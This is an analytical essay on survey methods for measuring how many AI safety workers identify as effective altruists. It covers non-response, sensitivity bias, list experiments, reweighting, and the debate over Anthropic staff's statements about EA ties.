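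The simplest explanation for the fall is that there were fewer effective altruists, and other measures from 2023 are consistent with this. New Giving What We Can pledges fell by about 70% from the year before, and the EA newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. But a staff member at 80,000 Hours pointed out that growth in late 2022 had been unusually fast, partly because of publicity for a book by MacAskill, so some decline was to be expected. The Centre for Effective Altruism described the drop in engagement with its own programmes in 2023 and 2024 as moderate, which suggests that the community did not shrink by as much as two fifths.

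Survey fatigue is a better explanation for the earlier falls in respondents than for the latest one. Rethink Priorities advertised the 2019 survey as two to three times as long as the 2018 one, and the 2020 survey as twice as long. A member of the survey team thought this probably explained why the number of respondents fell in both years. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* described a much shorter survey, which testers had finished in 10 minutes or less, and the number of respondents rose. The 2024 survey was just as short, so length can't explain the latest fall, although people may have been tired of surveys for other reasons.

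The most concrete difference between the 2022 and 2024 surveys is how long people had to respond. According to *Effective Altruism Survey*, the announcements went out on 31 October 2022 and 9 December 2024. The 2022 survey stayed open for about two months, until 1 January. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* gave a planned closing date of 31 December, about three weeks after the announcement, but allowed for a possible extension. Funding may also have mattered, since Rethink Priorities said in its funding appeal that more money would allow a larger sample.

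There is a way to separate a shrinking movement from a survey that reaches less of it, which is to compare the sample with groups whose size is known. Rethink Priorities did this for 2020 and put its reach among highly engaged effective altruists at 35%, down from 40% in 2019. If the movement had stayed the same size, the count should have been

2,513 × 35 / 40 = 2,199

The actual count was 2,166, so lower reach could explain nearly all of the fall. No such estimate appears to exist for 2024, so the 42% is weak evidence about how many people left.

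### How departures disappear from the data

People who stop calling themselves effective altruists often leave the mailing lists and websites where they would have seen the next survey. Repeated surveys of effective altruists will therefore understate how many people have dropped the label.

A commenter on the follow-up thought the satisfaction scores showed that the unhappiest people had stopped answering. More people chose scores from 3 to 5 than a year earlier, but about as many as before chose 2, and almost nobody chose 1. The commenter reasoned that if people were becoming less satisfied, the lowest scores should have become more common too. A researcher at Rethink Priorities replied that very few people had ever chosen the lowest scores, and that a sample of 398 was too small to interpret such differences. The commenter's explanation is plausible, but these data can't confirm it.

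An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 AI safety workers, of whom 800 accept the label. A survey that spreads mainly through EA channels gets answers from 40% of those 800 and 20% of the other 200. Of its 360 respondents, 320 accept the label, which is 89%, compared with 80% of all the workers.

Over the next two years, 160 of the 800 give up the label. They also unsubscribe from the newsletter and don't take the second survey. Everyone else responds at the same rate as before.

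| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| True number who accept the label | 800 | 640 |
| True share | 80% | 64% |
| Respondents who accept the label | 320 | 256 |
| Respondents who do not | 40 | 40 |
| Measured share | 89% | 86% |

The true share has fallen by 16 percentage points, but the measured share has fallen by just over 2. That smaller fall is well within the margin of error for samples this small, so an analyst would reasonably report no change. The only sign of the departures is the fall in respondents from 360 to 296, which the organisers could easily attribute to a shorter survey window.

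The measured fall depends heavily on whether the 160 people who left keep answering the survey. If they responded at the same 20% rate as others who reject the label, they would add 32 people to the second sample, and the measured share would be 78%. That fall of 11 points would be smaller than the real one but still easy to notice.

The same problem affects the follow-up figures. People could report that they had stopped working on EA projects only if they opened an email from an EA survey team or read the EA Forum. The true share of the 2022 community who had stopped is therefore probably higher than 4.3%, but the survey cannot show how much higher.

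### Three reasons the share could fall

Even if a survey did find that fewer AI safety workers accepted the label, this could happen because people dropped it, because newcomers never held it, or because different people answered. In this invented example, each of these alone lowers the share from 60% to 50%:

| What happened | Accept the label | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 300 | 500 | 60% |
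| 50 people drop the label | 250 | 500 | 50% |
| 250 newcomers arrive, and 75 of them accept it | 375 | 750 | 50% |
| The survey misses 100 people who accept it | 200 | 400 | 50% |

Only the second row describes people turning away from EA. In the third row, the number of effective altruists in the field has grown by a quarter, and in the fourth, only the survey has changed.

All three probably happened after 2022. Some people must have dropped the label, since 6.3% of a sample that over-represented loyal members had permanently stopped promoting EA. But the two FTX surveys mostly found people becoming quieter about EA, and neither measured how many AI safety workers stopped identifying with it.

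The evidence about newcomers is indirect but fairly strong, because most of the 2025 workforce probably joined while funders were moving money towards programmes that recruit directly for AI safety.

The EA Survey and the LessWrong census both lost a large share of their respondents, so changes in who answers are the easiest to see. A modest decline in identification with EA would be hard to detect among changes that large.

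## Whether people report the label candidly

Even a survey that reached every AI safety worker would give a wrong figure if people didn't answer candidly. The usual worry is that people hide their ties to EA, but they could also overstate them. EA organisations ran many of the surveys in this field, and respondents who want to please those organisations have a reason to say they identify as effective altruists.

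### Who the respondent thinks is listening

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions all hold. They must have an audience in mind, believe it could learn or guess their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect bad consequences if they give a different one. The audience can be an interviewer, an employer, a government or the respondents themselves.

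Suppose a research fellow hoping for a grant from an EA funder fills in an EA organisation's form that asks whether they identify as an effective altruist. If the fellow thinks the funder might see the answers, all four conditions hold and the fellow is under pressure to say yes. A year later, the same person works for a US government agency and is asked the same question in a staff questionnaire. "No" is now the safer answer because of the Department of War's slogan of September 2026.

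The effect on the totals could be large. Suppose that 40% of AI safety workers privately accept the label. In a survey run by an EA organisation, a tenth of the others say yes anyway:

40% + 0.1 × 60% = 46%

In a survey run by an employer who dislikes EA, a quarter of those who accept the label deny it:

40% − 0.25 × 40% = 30%

These percentages are invented, but they show how the reported share could fall by 16 points between the first survey and the second even though nobody had changed their mind. The two pressures can also cancel out within one survey. If nonprofit staff overstate their identification with effective altruism and government staff understate theirs, the total may be about right while the gap between the two groups looks much wider than it is.

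### What two Anthropic staff told WIRED

In 2025 WIRED asked people at the AI company Anthropic about effective altruism (EA). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she was no expert on the subject. "I don't identify with that terminology," she said, adding that she had the impression the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

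The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (2025) responded to these statements by listing the company's ties to the movement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that has some control over the company. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and a commenter found a 2017 wedding website on which the couple said they were both excited about EA. The post did not object to either Amodei declining the label, but argued that it was dishonest to suggest that the company had no strong ties to the movement. Some commenters called the statements lies.

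Others defended the two women. One argued that they were being honest about not belonging to the EA community, and that pledges signed more than ten years ago are weak evidence of where they stand now. He noted that another early signatory had publicly lost patience with EA years before. Several people suspected that the journalist had caught the speakers off guard or picked their most awkward lines. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist, and knows many colleagues who do, thought the quotes were misleading in isolation. The employee described the company as far more EA-influenced than almost any other large firm but far less so than an actual EA organisation.

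Of these statements, only Daniela Amodei's is about whether the speaker identifies with the label, and it may well be true. Someone can be excited about EA in 2017 and not identify with it in 2025. If she answered "no" on a survey, that could be accurate even if her critics are right that she played down how much she knows about the movement. Askell was describing the company, not herself. According to commenters, Askell's website still prominently displays her pledge, which suggests she isn't hiding a connection to EA.

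The episode is also poor evidence of how ordinary staff would answer a survey. An executive speaking on the record represents a company, and a careless phrase can end up in a headline, whereas an engineer answering an online survey risks much less.

### Is "EA-adjacent" an evasion?

On April Fools' Day 2023, *It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now* joked about discomfort with the label by announcing that the EA Forum was changing its name. The WIRED quotes later started an argument about that discomfort.

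In *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* (2025), a Forum writer who posts as Mjreard argues that calling oneself "EA adjacent" is an evasion. In Mjreard's view, many of the people who do this would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022, and they still hold the same beliefs and work on the same problems. They can say "adjacent" without feeling dishonest because they have privately redefined "effective altruist" to mean an overconfident utilitarian who ignores every other point of view, and they truthfully don't fit that description. The person asking usually means something simpler, like someone who goes to the conferences and writes on the Forum. Mjreard thinks the shock of FTX's collapse led effective altruists to overestimate how much outsiders care, and accepts that most of this evasion is not deliberate.

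If this is right, survey designers can partly fix the problem by defining "effective altruist" on the form, which leaves respondents less room to use their own definitions.

Some people have practical reasons to keep quiet. Pham (2024), who organised events for EA Switzerland, described speakers who turned down invitations to protect their public image, especially in policy, and a job application that failed partly because of the affiliation. In *On owning our EA affiliation*, Pham still urged more openness, arguing that the public will mostly hear about EA's scandals if the people it has helped never mention it. Mjreard (2025), in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, describes a growing view that AI work now needs alliances too broad for a niche ideology, and considers it dangerous to take that view too far. Someone who holds that view might drop the label in public for strategic reasons and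 still accept it in private.

The people who decline the label mostly gave different reasons, and many of them are plainly sincere:

- One had worked as a cause-area organiser for a local EA chapter and attended EA Global, but found the label "incredibly arrogant" because it implies being more effective and more altruistic than other people. The same person still could not say what EA's key principles were, having heard contradictory accounts from its members.
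- One had been committed to EA since 2012 and became "adjacent" before FTX failed, after raising concerns about racism with people at the Centre for Effective Altruism and finding their response weak. Another commenter thought those concerns rested on factual mistakes.
- One said that in the UK many people working in EA areas, the commenter included, did not call themselves effective altruists even before 2020. They saw EA as a question to work on, which made little sense as an identity.
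- One, who works with the campaign group PauseAI, identified with EA less because much of the community was hostile to advocacy and too close to the AI industry, but always explained the connection when asked.
- One had discovered EA about a year earlier, well after FTX, and agreed with many of its core principles. This person would never use the label because listeners would picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech.

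Another commenter suggested that people at Anthropic might reject the label because many effective altruists think it important to debate whether anyone should try to build human-level AI, and Anthropic has already decided to try.

These reasons count against reading "adjacent" as a polite form of "yes". Several of them predate FTX, so Mjreard's account cannot apply to everybody. But people may not know their own motives. One commenter who sometimes says "adjacent" listed several reasons: seeing typical effective altruists as more hardcore, concern about future jobs, wanting to be persuasive, and an unconscious sense of status. The commenter suspected that the strategic explanations were a flattering story.

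A person can also give different answers to different people without hiding anything. A development economist wrote in reply to Pham that he or she tells other development economists about being an effective altruist, because they take it to mean caring about cost-effectiveness. In the San Francisco Bay Area, people would take it to mean thinking that AI risk is a big deal, which the economist does not. AI safety workers would be less misunderstood there, since they do think so.

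While others were moving away from the label, Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* in April 2025 that he still identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent", and that FTX had no bearing on whether he endorsed the philosophy. The statement scored 123 in Forum votes, and one reader urged other prominent people to do the same. Nothing suggests that Nanda wrote it to win approval, but the response shows that this audience likes that answer. Another reader, who had followed Giving What We Can since it had a few hundred members, replied that they no longer felt an affinity with EA because it had become a movement about AI, a change that "has nothing to do with FTX".

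### What anonymity can fix

Research on drug use, abortion and sexual behaviour gives some idea of how much people misreport. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) found that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties, so they should answer more candidly on forms they fill in alone than in interviews. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes a Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned people to a phone or web survey and checked their answers against electoral records. On the phone, 4.2% wrongly claimed to have voted, versus 2.8% on the web.

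The EA Survey and the LessWrong census are online forms, so they already have this advantage. Promising anonymity as well may not add much. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the evidence on such promises is limited, and that stressing them too much can make a question seem more dangerous. Respondents also have reason to doubt the promise, since a postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. In a field of a few thousand people, an employer and a job title might be enough to identify someone. Leaving out questions about employer and job title would protect respondents better than a promise, but analysts then couldn't separate AI company staff from nonprofit staff.

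Even in an anonymous survey, people want to think well of themselves. Someone who takes pride in being independent-minded may therefore resist any label.

Blair and colleagues analysed 264 comparisons between direct questions and an indirect method described below. Direct answers were typically distorted by less than 10 percentage points, and by close to zero for measures of prejudice. The distortion can be much larger for crimes. In a Ugandan study that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 85% of the businesses that had evaded tax denied it. Calling oneself an effective altruist is not a crime, and in 2023 AI safety experts guessed, on average, that non-EAs in the field saw the movement neutrally. A distortion of under 10 points is therefore a reasonable guess for an anonymous online survey, though neither review covers a label like this one. Even 10 points would matter for the trend, because new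 pressure to deny the label after 2022 could produce a fall of that size by itself.

### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people report a sensitive fact without revealing it individually. An organiser splits respondents at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, for example:

1. I have lived in more than one country.
2. I have a doctorate.
3. I cycle to work.
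4. I own a pet.

One group of respondents sees four statements and writes down only how many apply to them. A second group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I consider myself an effective altruist", and also gives only a number, so an answer of "3" doesn't reveal which three statements apply.

Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the four harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages, and any difference comes from the fifth. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, the estimated share who accept the label is 2.3 − 1.9 = 0.4, or 40%.

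This method works only if everyone counts honestly and the extra statement does not change how people answer the others. It also fails to hide the answers of people in the second group who write "5", which shows that they accept the label, or "0", which shows that they do not. Organisers can make this rarer by choosing harmless statements that seldom all apply to the same person.

The great weakness is noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference is

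√(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n)

For a standard error of 10 percentage points, 2/n must equal 0.01, so each of the two groups needs 200 people. The total of 400 is 36% of a field of 1,100 or 13% of a field of 3,000. Even then, an estimate of 40% would have a 95% interval from about 20% to 60%. If all 1,100 people in the low estimate of the field's size took part, the margin would still be about 12 points either way.

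A direct question to the same 400 people has a standard error of only 2.5 points when the true share is near half. The list experiment would come closer to the truth on average only if the bias in the direct question were larger than

√(10² − 2.5²) = 9.7 points

That is about the upper end of what Blair and colleagues typically found. To measure change, the organiser would need two list experiments, and with 400 people in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 28 points. In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists, one of which includes the label. This roughly halves the variance, so about 200 people would be enough for a standard error of 10 points.

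There is some doubt about whether list experiments work at all. Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, pooled 303 estimates from 89 articles and found that list experiments did better than direct questions on average, but that results varied widely. Those comparisons all rest on the assumption that a higher figure for an embarrassing trait is more accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and in both the direct question was more accurate, apparently because people misunderstood the task or wrote down a plausible number. The assumption that higher figures are more accurate is especially weak for the EA label, since some people may claim the label when it doesn't fit them. If careless counting by respondents raised the estimate, the result would look the same as if effective altruists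 had disclosed an identity they usually hide.

A cheaper test would be for an EA organisation and a university to run a survey together, showing half of the respondents one host's name above the question and half the other's. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points, half that of a list experiment of the same size. The test would show how much the named host affects people's answers, but not which answers were true.

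### Comparing the label with behaviour

Researchers can also ask about behaviour, such as taking the Giving What We Can pledge or attending EA conferences, and look for people who do these things but decline the label. Answers about behaviour depend less on how each person defines "effective altruist".

Someone who has taken the pledge but declines the label is not necessarily concealing anything. About 15 of the "subscribers" in the 2018 EA Survey had taken the pledge, and they declined the label four years before FTX failed, when they had little reason to hide it. Most of the people who accepted the label had not pledged, so checking for a pledge would be a poor substitute for asking people whether they identify as effective altruists.

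Past behaviour is especially misleading because people who signed a pledge in 2012 stay on the list even if they have since changed their minds. Conference attendance is more current, but some people go mainly to recruit.

The comparison would be more useful if organisers followed the same people over time. If fewer workers accepted the label while they kept donating and going to conferences, organisers could ask those who had dropped it whether they would give the same answer to a close friend and to a journalist. People who had sincerely changed their minds would mostly say yes, while people who were only being careful in public might admit to a difference.

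Answers about behaviour can be distorted in the same way as answers about the label, since anyone hiding a connection to EA also has a reason not to mention attending EA conferences. Survey organisers could check answers against the pledge list or attendance records, but they would need respondents' names, and people who are wary of the label are the least likely to give them.

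## How far recruitment and non-response could move the figures

Even candid answers are misleading if they come from an unrepresentative group. These are the main surveys, with the number invited wherever the organisers knew it:

| Survey | Organiser | Channel | Invited | Answered | What it asked about EA | Can AI safety workers be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey 2014 | .impact and Charity Science | LessWrong and EA channels | 2,408 page visitors | 1,146 | Label, yes or no | No |
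| EA Survey 2018 | Rethink Priorities | EA newsletter, groups and sites | Unknown | 3,537 | Label, yes or no | No |
| Longtermist survey 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Advisers' recommendations | 242 | 217 | Engagement and influences | Sorted by career, but no split published |
| EA Survey 2022 and 2024 | Rethink Priorities | EA channels and one blog | Unknown | 3,567 and 2,078 | Engagement | No |
| FTX questions, December 2022 | Rethink Priorities with CEA | EA Survey respondents | Unknown | 1,312 | Trust, and associating with EA in public | No |
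| FTX follow-up, December 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Email and the EA Forum | About 1,600 by email | 398 | Satisfaction and behaviour | No |
| LessWrong census 2023 and 2024 | A LessWrong user | The site itself | Unknown | 558 and 279 | Membership: yes, sorta, no | Only roughly |
| Astral Codex Ten 2022 and 2025 | Scott Alexander | The blog itself | Unknown | 7,341 and 5,975 | Label: yes, sorta, no | No |
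| Influences survey 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Ad hoc, partly through grantees | Unknown | 329 | Influences | No split published |
| AI safety experts 2023 | CEA | Personal invitation | 54 | 19 | EA's effect on the field, and its brand | Yes, all of them |
| Meta Coordination Forum 2023 | CEA | Personal invitation | 45 | 41 | How EA and AI safety should relate | No |
| Alignment researchers 2024 | AE Studio | LessWrong post | Unknown | About 125 | No label result published | Yes, all of them |
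| Effective altruists 2024 | AE Studio | EA Forum post | Unknown | About 250 | Engagement and FTX | Left out by design |
| Existential security summit 2026 | CEA | Attendees | Unknown | 59 | Nothing | No split published |

None of these surveys both asked about the label and published the answers of AI safety workers. Nearly all of them recruited through EA organisations, LessWrong or a blog with many of the same readers. The main difference between them is whether the organiser had a list of names from which to calculate a response rate. For most of the open surveys, nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it.

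### What non-response can do

The damage depends on how many people did not answer and on how much they differ from those who did, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter of a report by a US scientific advisory body. For a percentage, the formula is:

error = share who did not answer × (percentage among those who answered − percentage among those who did not)

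CEA's expert survey, which Justen and colleagues reported, had 19 answers from 54 invitations. Suppose that it had asked about the label and that 60% of the 19 had accepted it. (The 60% is invented.) If none of the other 35 people accepts the label, the share among all 54 is

0.60 × 19 / 54 = 21%

If all 35 accept it, the share is

(0.60 × 19 + 35) / 54 = 86%

The gap between these two bounds always equals the share of people who did not answer, which is 65 points here. It would be at least 75 points for the FTX follow-up, which Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024) reported in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*.

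Neither extreme is likely. If 40% of the 35 non-respondents accepted the label, the survey's 60% would be too high by 0.65 × (60 − 40) = 13 points, and the true share would be 47%, which is still a minority. Even if everyone had responded, the result would describe only the 54 people CEA chose to invite.

A response rate of 35% is not enough reason to dismiss a survey. The National Research Council reports that Groves and Peytcheva (2008) compiled 59 studies that had measured non-response bias and found very little correlation between the bias and the non-response rate. It also cites a comparison in which a five-day poll with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one with a 50% response rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items. The other seven differed by 4 to 8 percentage points.

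Non-response could easily distort the figures for the EA label. People who volunteer answer surveys more often than people who don't, and American surveys have probably over-represented them more and more as response rates fell. Weighting by age or sex cannot fix this, because volunteers answer more often within each of those groups too. People who accept the EA label may also answer more often, since in the 2018 EA Survey they were more than twice as likely to volunteer for an EA cause as people who accepted only the ideas.

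If AI safety workers who identify as effective altruists are more likely to answer surveys, even a survey sent to every AI safety worker would overstate their share. Suppose 40% of workers identify as effective altruists, and 30% of that group responds, compared with 20% of the rest. That group would then make up half the respondents.

### Recruiting through EA channels

Recruitment can cause a larger error than this, because people who never receive an invitation are not counted even as non-respondents. In an invented example, half of a field of 2,000 people reads EA forums. The organisers post the survey link on those forums, and a few people from the other half hear about it from friends.

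| | Forum readers | Non-readers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety workers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Accept the label | 600 (60%) | 200 (20%) | 800 (40%) |
| Respondents | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Respondents who accept it | 162 (60%) | 6 (20%) | 168 (56%) |

The survey overstates the share by 16 points, even though everyone answered truthfully and the respondents in each half were typical of that half. Recruiting twice as many respondents in the same way would narrow the margin of error but still give 56%.

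An analyst who knew that readers were half of the field could correct this by reweighting. Readers supplied 90% of the answers and should count for 50%, so each reader's answer gets a weight of 50/90, or 0.56. Non-readers supplied 10%, so each of their answers gets a weight of 50/10, or 5. The corrected share is

(162 × 0.56 + 6 × 5) / 300 = 40%

The correction gives thirty people half the total weight, which raises the margin of error from about 6 percentage points to about 8.

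No one could correct the existing surveys for recruitment through EA forums and newsletters, because nobody has published the share of AI safety workers who read them. The corrected figure depends heavily on that share. With the same 300 answers, it would be 32% if the forums reached 30% of the field and 48% if they reached 70%.

The method also assumes that the 30 non-readers who answered are like the 970 or so who did not. But a non-reader who hears about an EA survey probably has a friend in the movement, and so may be more likely to accept the label. If 20% of the non-readers who answered accepted the label but only 10% of all non-readers would, the true share would be 35%, while the corrected figure would still be 40%.

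An analyst could use McAleese's count of the workforce to make a cruder correction by type of employer. Government staff are about 12% of that count, so if they made up only 3% of a sample, the analyst could give their answers more weight. This would help with the shortage of officials, but forum readers would still be over-represented among nonprofit staff.

### Writing to published authors

Some surveys of AI researchers contact people who have published papers instead of recruiting through forums. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI. None of them is a survey of AI safety workers, and none appears to have a published result on whether respondents identify as effective altruists. But their methods show what organisers can do once they have a list of people to contact.

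*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of people who had published in 2022 at five AI conferences or in one journal. The researchers collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. Excluding addresses that failed, they reached 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. They offered everyone $50 after a pilot in which the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

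Grace and colleagues knew whom they had invited, so they could use public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. If the same is true of AI safety workers, a survey of them will underrepresent company staff and senior researchers, who may well differ from nonprofit staff in how often they identify as effective altruists.

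Fixed rules for choosing invitees also make it easier to track trends. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that AI Impacts has asked almost identical questions in four waves, with 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. In 2023 the survey expanded from two publication venues to six, which could have spoiled the comparison with earlier waves, so Grace and colleagues checked respondents from the original two venues and found very similar opinions. The EA Survey can't run an equivalent check because its recruitment channels change and it has no list of people to invite.

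This method's main weakness in surveying AI safety workers is that it leaves many of them out. Policy staff, grantmakers and people who run training programmes rarely publish at machine learning conferences. Many technical newcomers would be missing too, such as the MATS alumni who publish on LessWrong instead. A list of 2022 authors also excludes anyone who entered the field later.

The samples also contain few AI safety workers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, and that a handful of people wrote to check that interested colleagues had received an invitation. She uses the 10.3% of respondents who had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a rough upper limit on the number of safety researchers. That is about 286 people if every respondent answered the question, and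 many of them presumably did not work on AI safety.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London built a much larger list for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They found no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they took 165,226 names from papers on a preprint site and emailed 99,516 of them in 2024. Preprints include more people from companies and the public sector than journals do. The response rate was 7.6% counting everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed are only 4.3% of the people invited. When asked for their single biggest worry about AI, about 126 people, or 3.4% of those who answered, named existential risk. Even a survey this large may therefore include only a few hundred people who work on AI safety.

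Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to get around this by adding safety researchers by hand. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About 10 of those (9.3%) were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship with which Field was affiliated. The averages published for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so apparently only seven of them rated the statements about AI risk. If Field had asked about the EA label, the answers would have reflected that fellowship more than AI safety as a whole.

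### What EA funding does to trust

Researchers may not see a survey's sender as neutral, even when it goes to a neutral mailing list. When the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected that EA had influenced the questions, because AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't respond to emails from strangers asking for more work.

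None of the three gave the funding as a reason. Dietterich and van Erven objected to how the survey asked about extinction, and Mitchell's reason would apply to almost any survey. Grace told the magazine that it would be hard to answer a complaint about her team being effective altruists: "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something."

AI Impacts has some evidence that its name has little effect on whether people respond. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and every combination got a response rate of 8 to 9% before further reminders. She also changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined the survey why they did so. Only 12 replied, two of whom said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from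 such research. Grace also argues that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to bend the results to please a funder.

This is fairly reassuring for a survey about the future of AI, but less so for one about whether people identify as effective altruists, because the people most likely to distrust an EA-funded organiser are also the most likely to say they don't.

### A design that would do better

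A better survey would start from a list of staff. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a small precedent, reports on a questionnaire about what AI companies should do, sent to 92 experts at those companies, in academia and in civil society. Fifty-one (55%) replied, so people in all these places can be willing to answer when contacted directly.

The survey's organisers could start with McAleese's list of organisations, add safety teams at AI companies, government institutes and university groups, and then use recent papers to find people working elsewhere. Company staff would be the hardest to find, because companies seldom publish full team lists. A company could forward the invitation and report how many people received it, although some staff might then worry about who would see their answers.

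Respondents could help test the list by naming two people at other organisations who work on AI safety. If 30% of those people were missing from the list, it would probably lack at least 30% of the field, because well-connected people are more likely both to be named and to be on the list.

The sponsor should have no stake in the answer, but this is hard to arrange. A university team without EA money would avoid the suspicion that AI Impacts faced, but some academics are known critics of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, present their result on existential risk as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. An AI safety worker who had read that might distrust a survey from them as much as a critic of EA would distrust one from CEA. Two hosts with different reputations, or a commercial polling firm, might be trusted more widely. The invitation could describe the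 subject as careers and professional communities without mentioning effective altruism, just as Grace's invitation did not mention extinction.

The question should offer "yes", "EA-adjacent" and "no", with a one-line definition of each. "EA-adjacent" is better than the "sorta" used in the reader surveys because people already describe themselves that way. Respondents should also give the year they started working on AI safety, their type of employer and whether they read EA forums. The year would roughly separate newcomers from people who dropped the label, and the forum answers would provide some of the data needed for survey weights, which nobody has published.

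Finally, the organisers would go back to a random sample of the people who had not answered. Suppose, with invented figures, that the list has 1,500 names, 600 people (40%) answer, and 45% of them say yes. The worst-case bounds for the whole list run from 18% to 78%. The organisers then pick 100 of the 900 non-respondents at random, telephone them, offer more money and ask only the question about the label. Seventy answer, and 30% of those say yes. The new estimate is

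0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 30% = 36%

with a margin of error of about 6 points. Some doubt remains about the 30 people who refused again. If all of them, and everyone like them, would have said no, the share on the list would be 31%, and if all would have said yes, it would be 49%.

The follow-up narrows the worst-case range from 60 points to 18, but only because most of the 100 people answered. The National Research Council warns that follow-up surveys need high response rates and tend to be expensive. This one would be fairly cheap because the field is small. Paying 600 people $50 and another 70 people $200 would cost $44,000, not counting the work of building the list.
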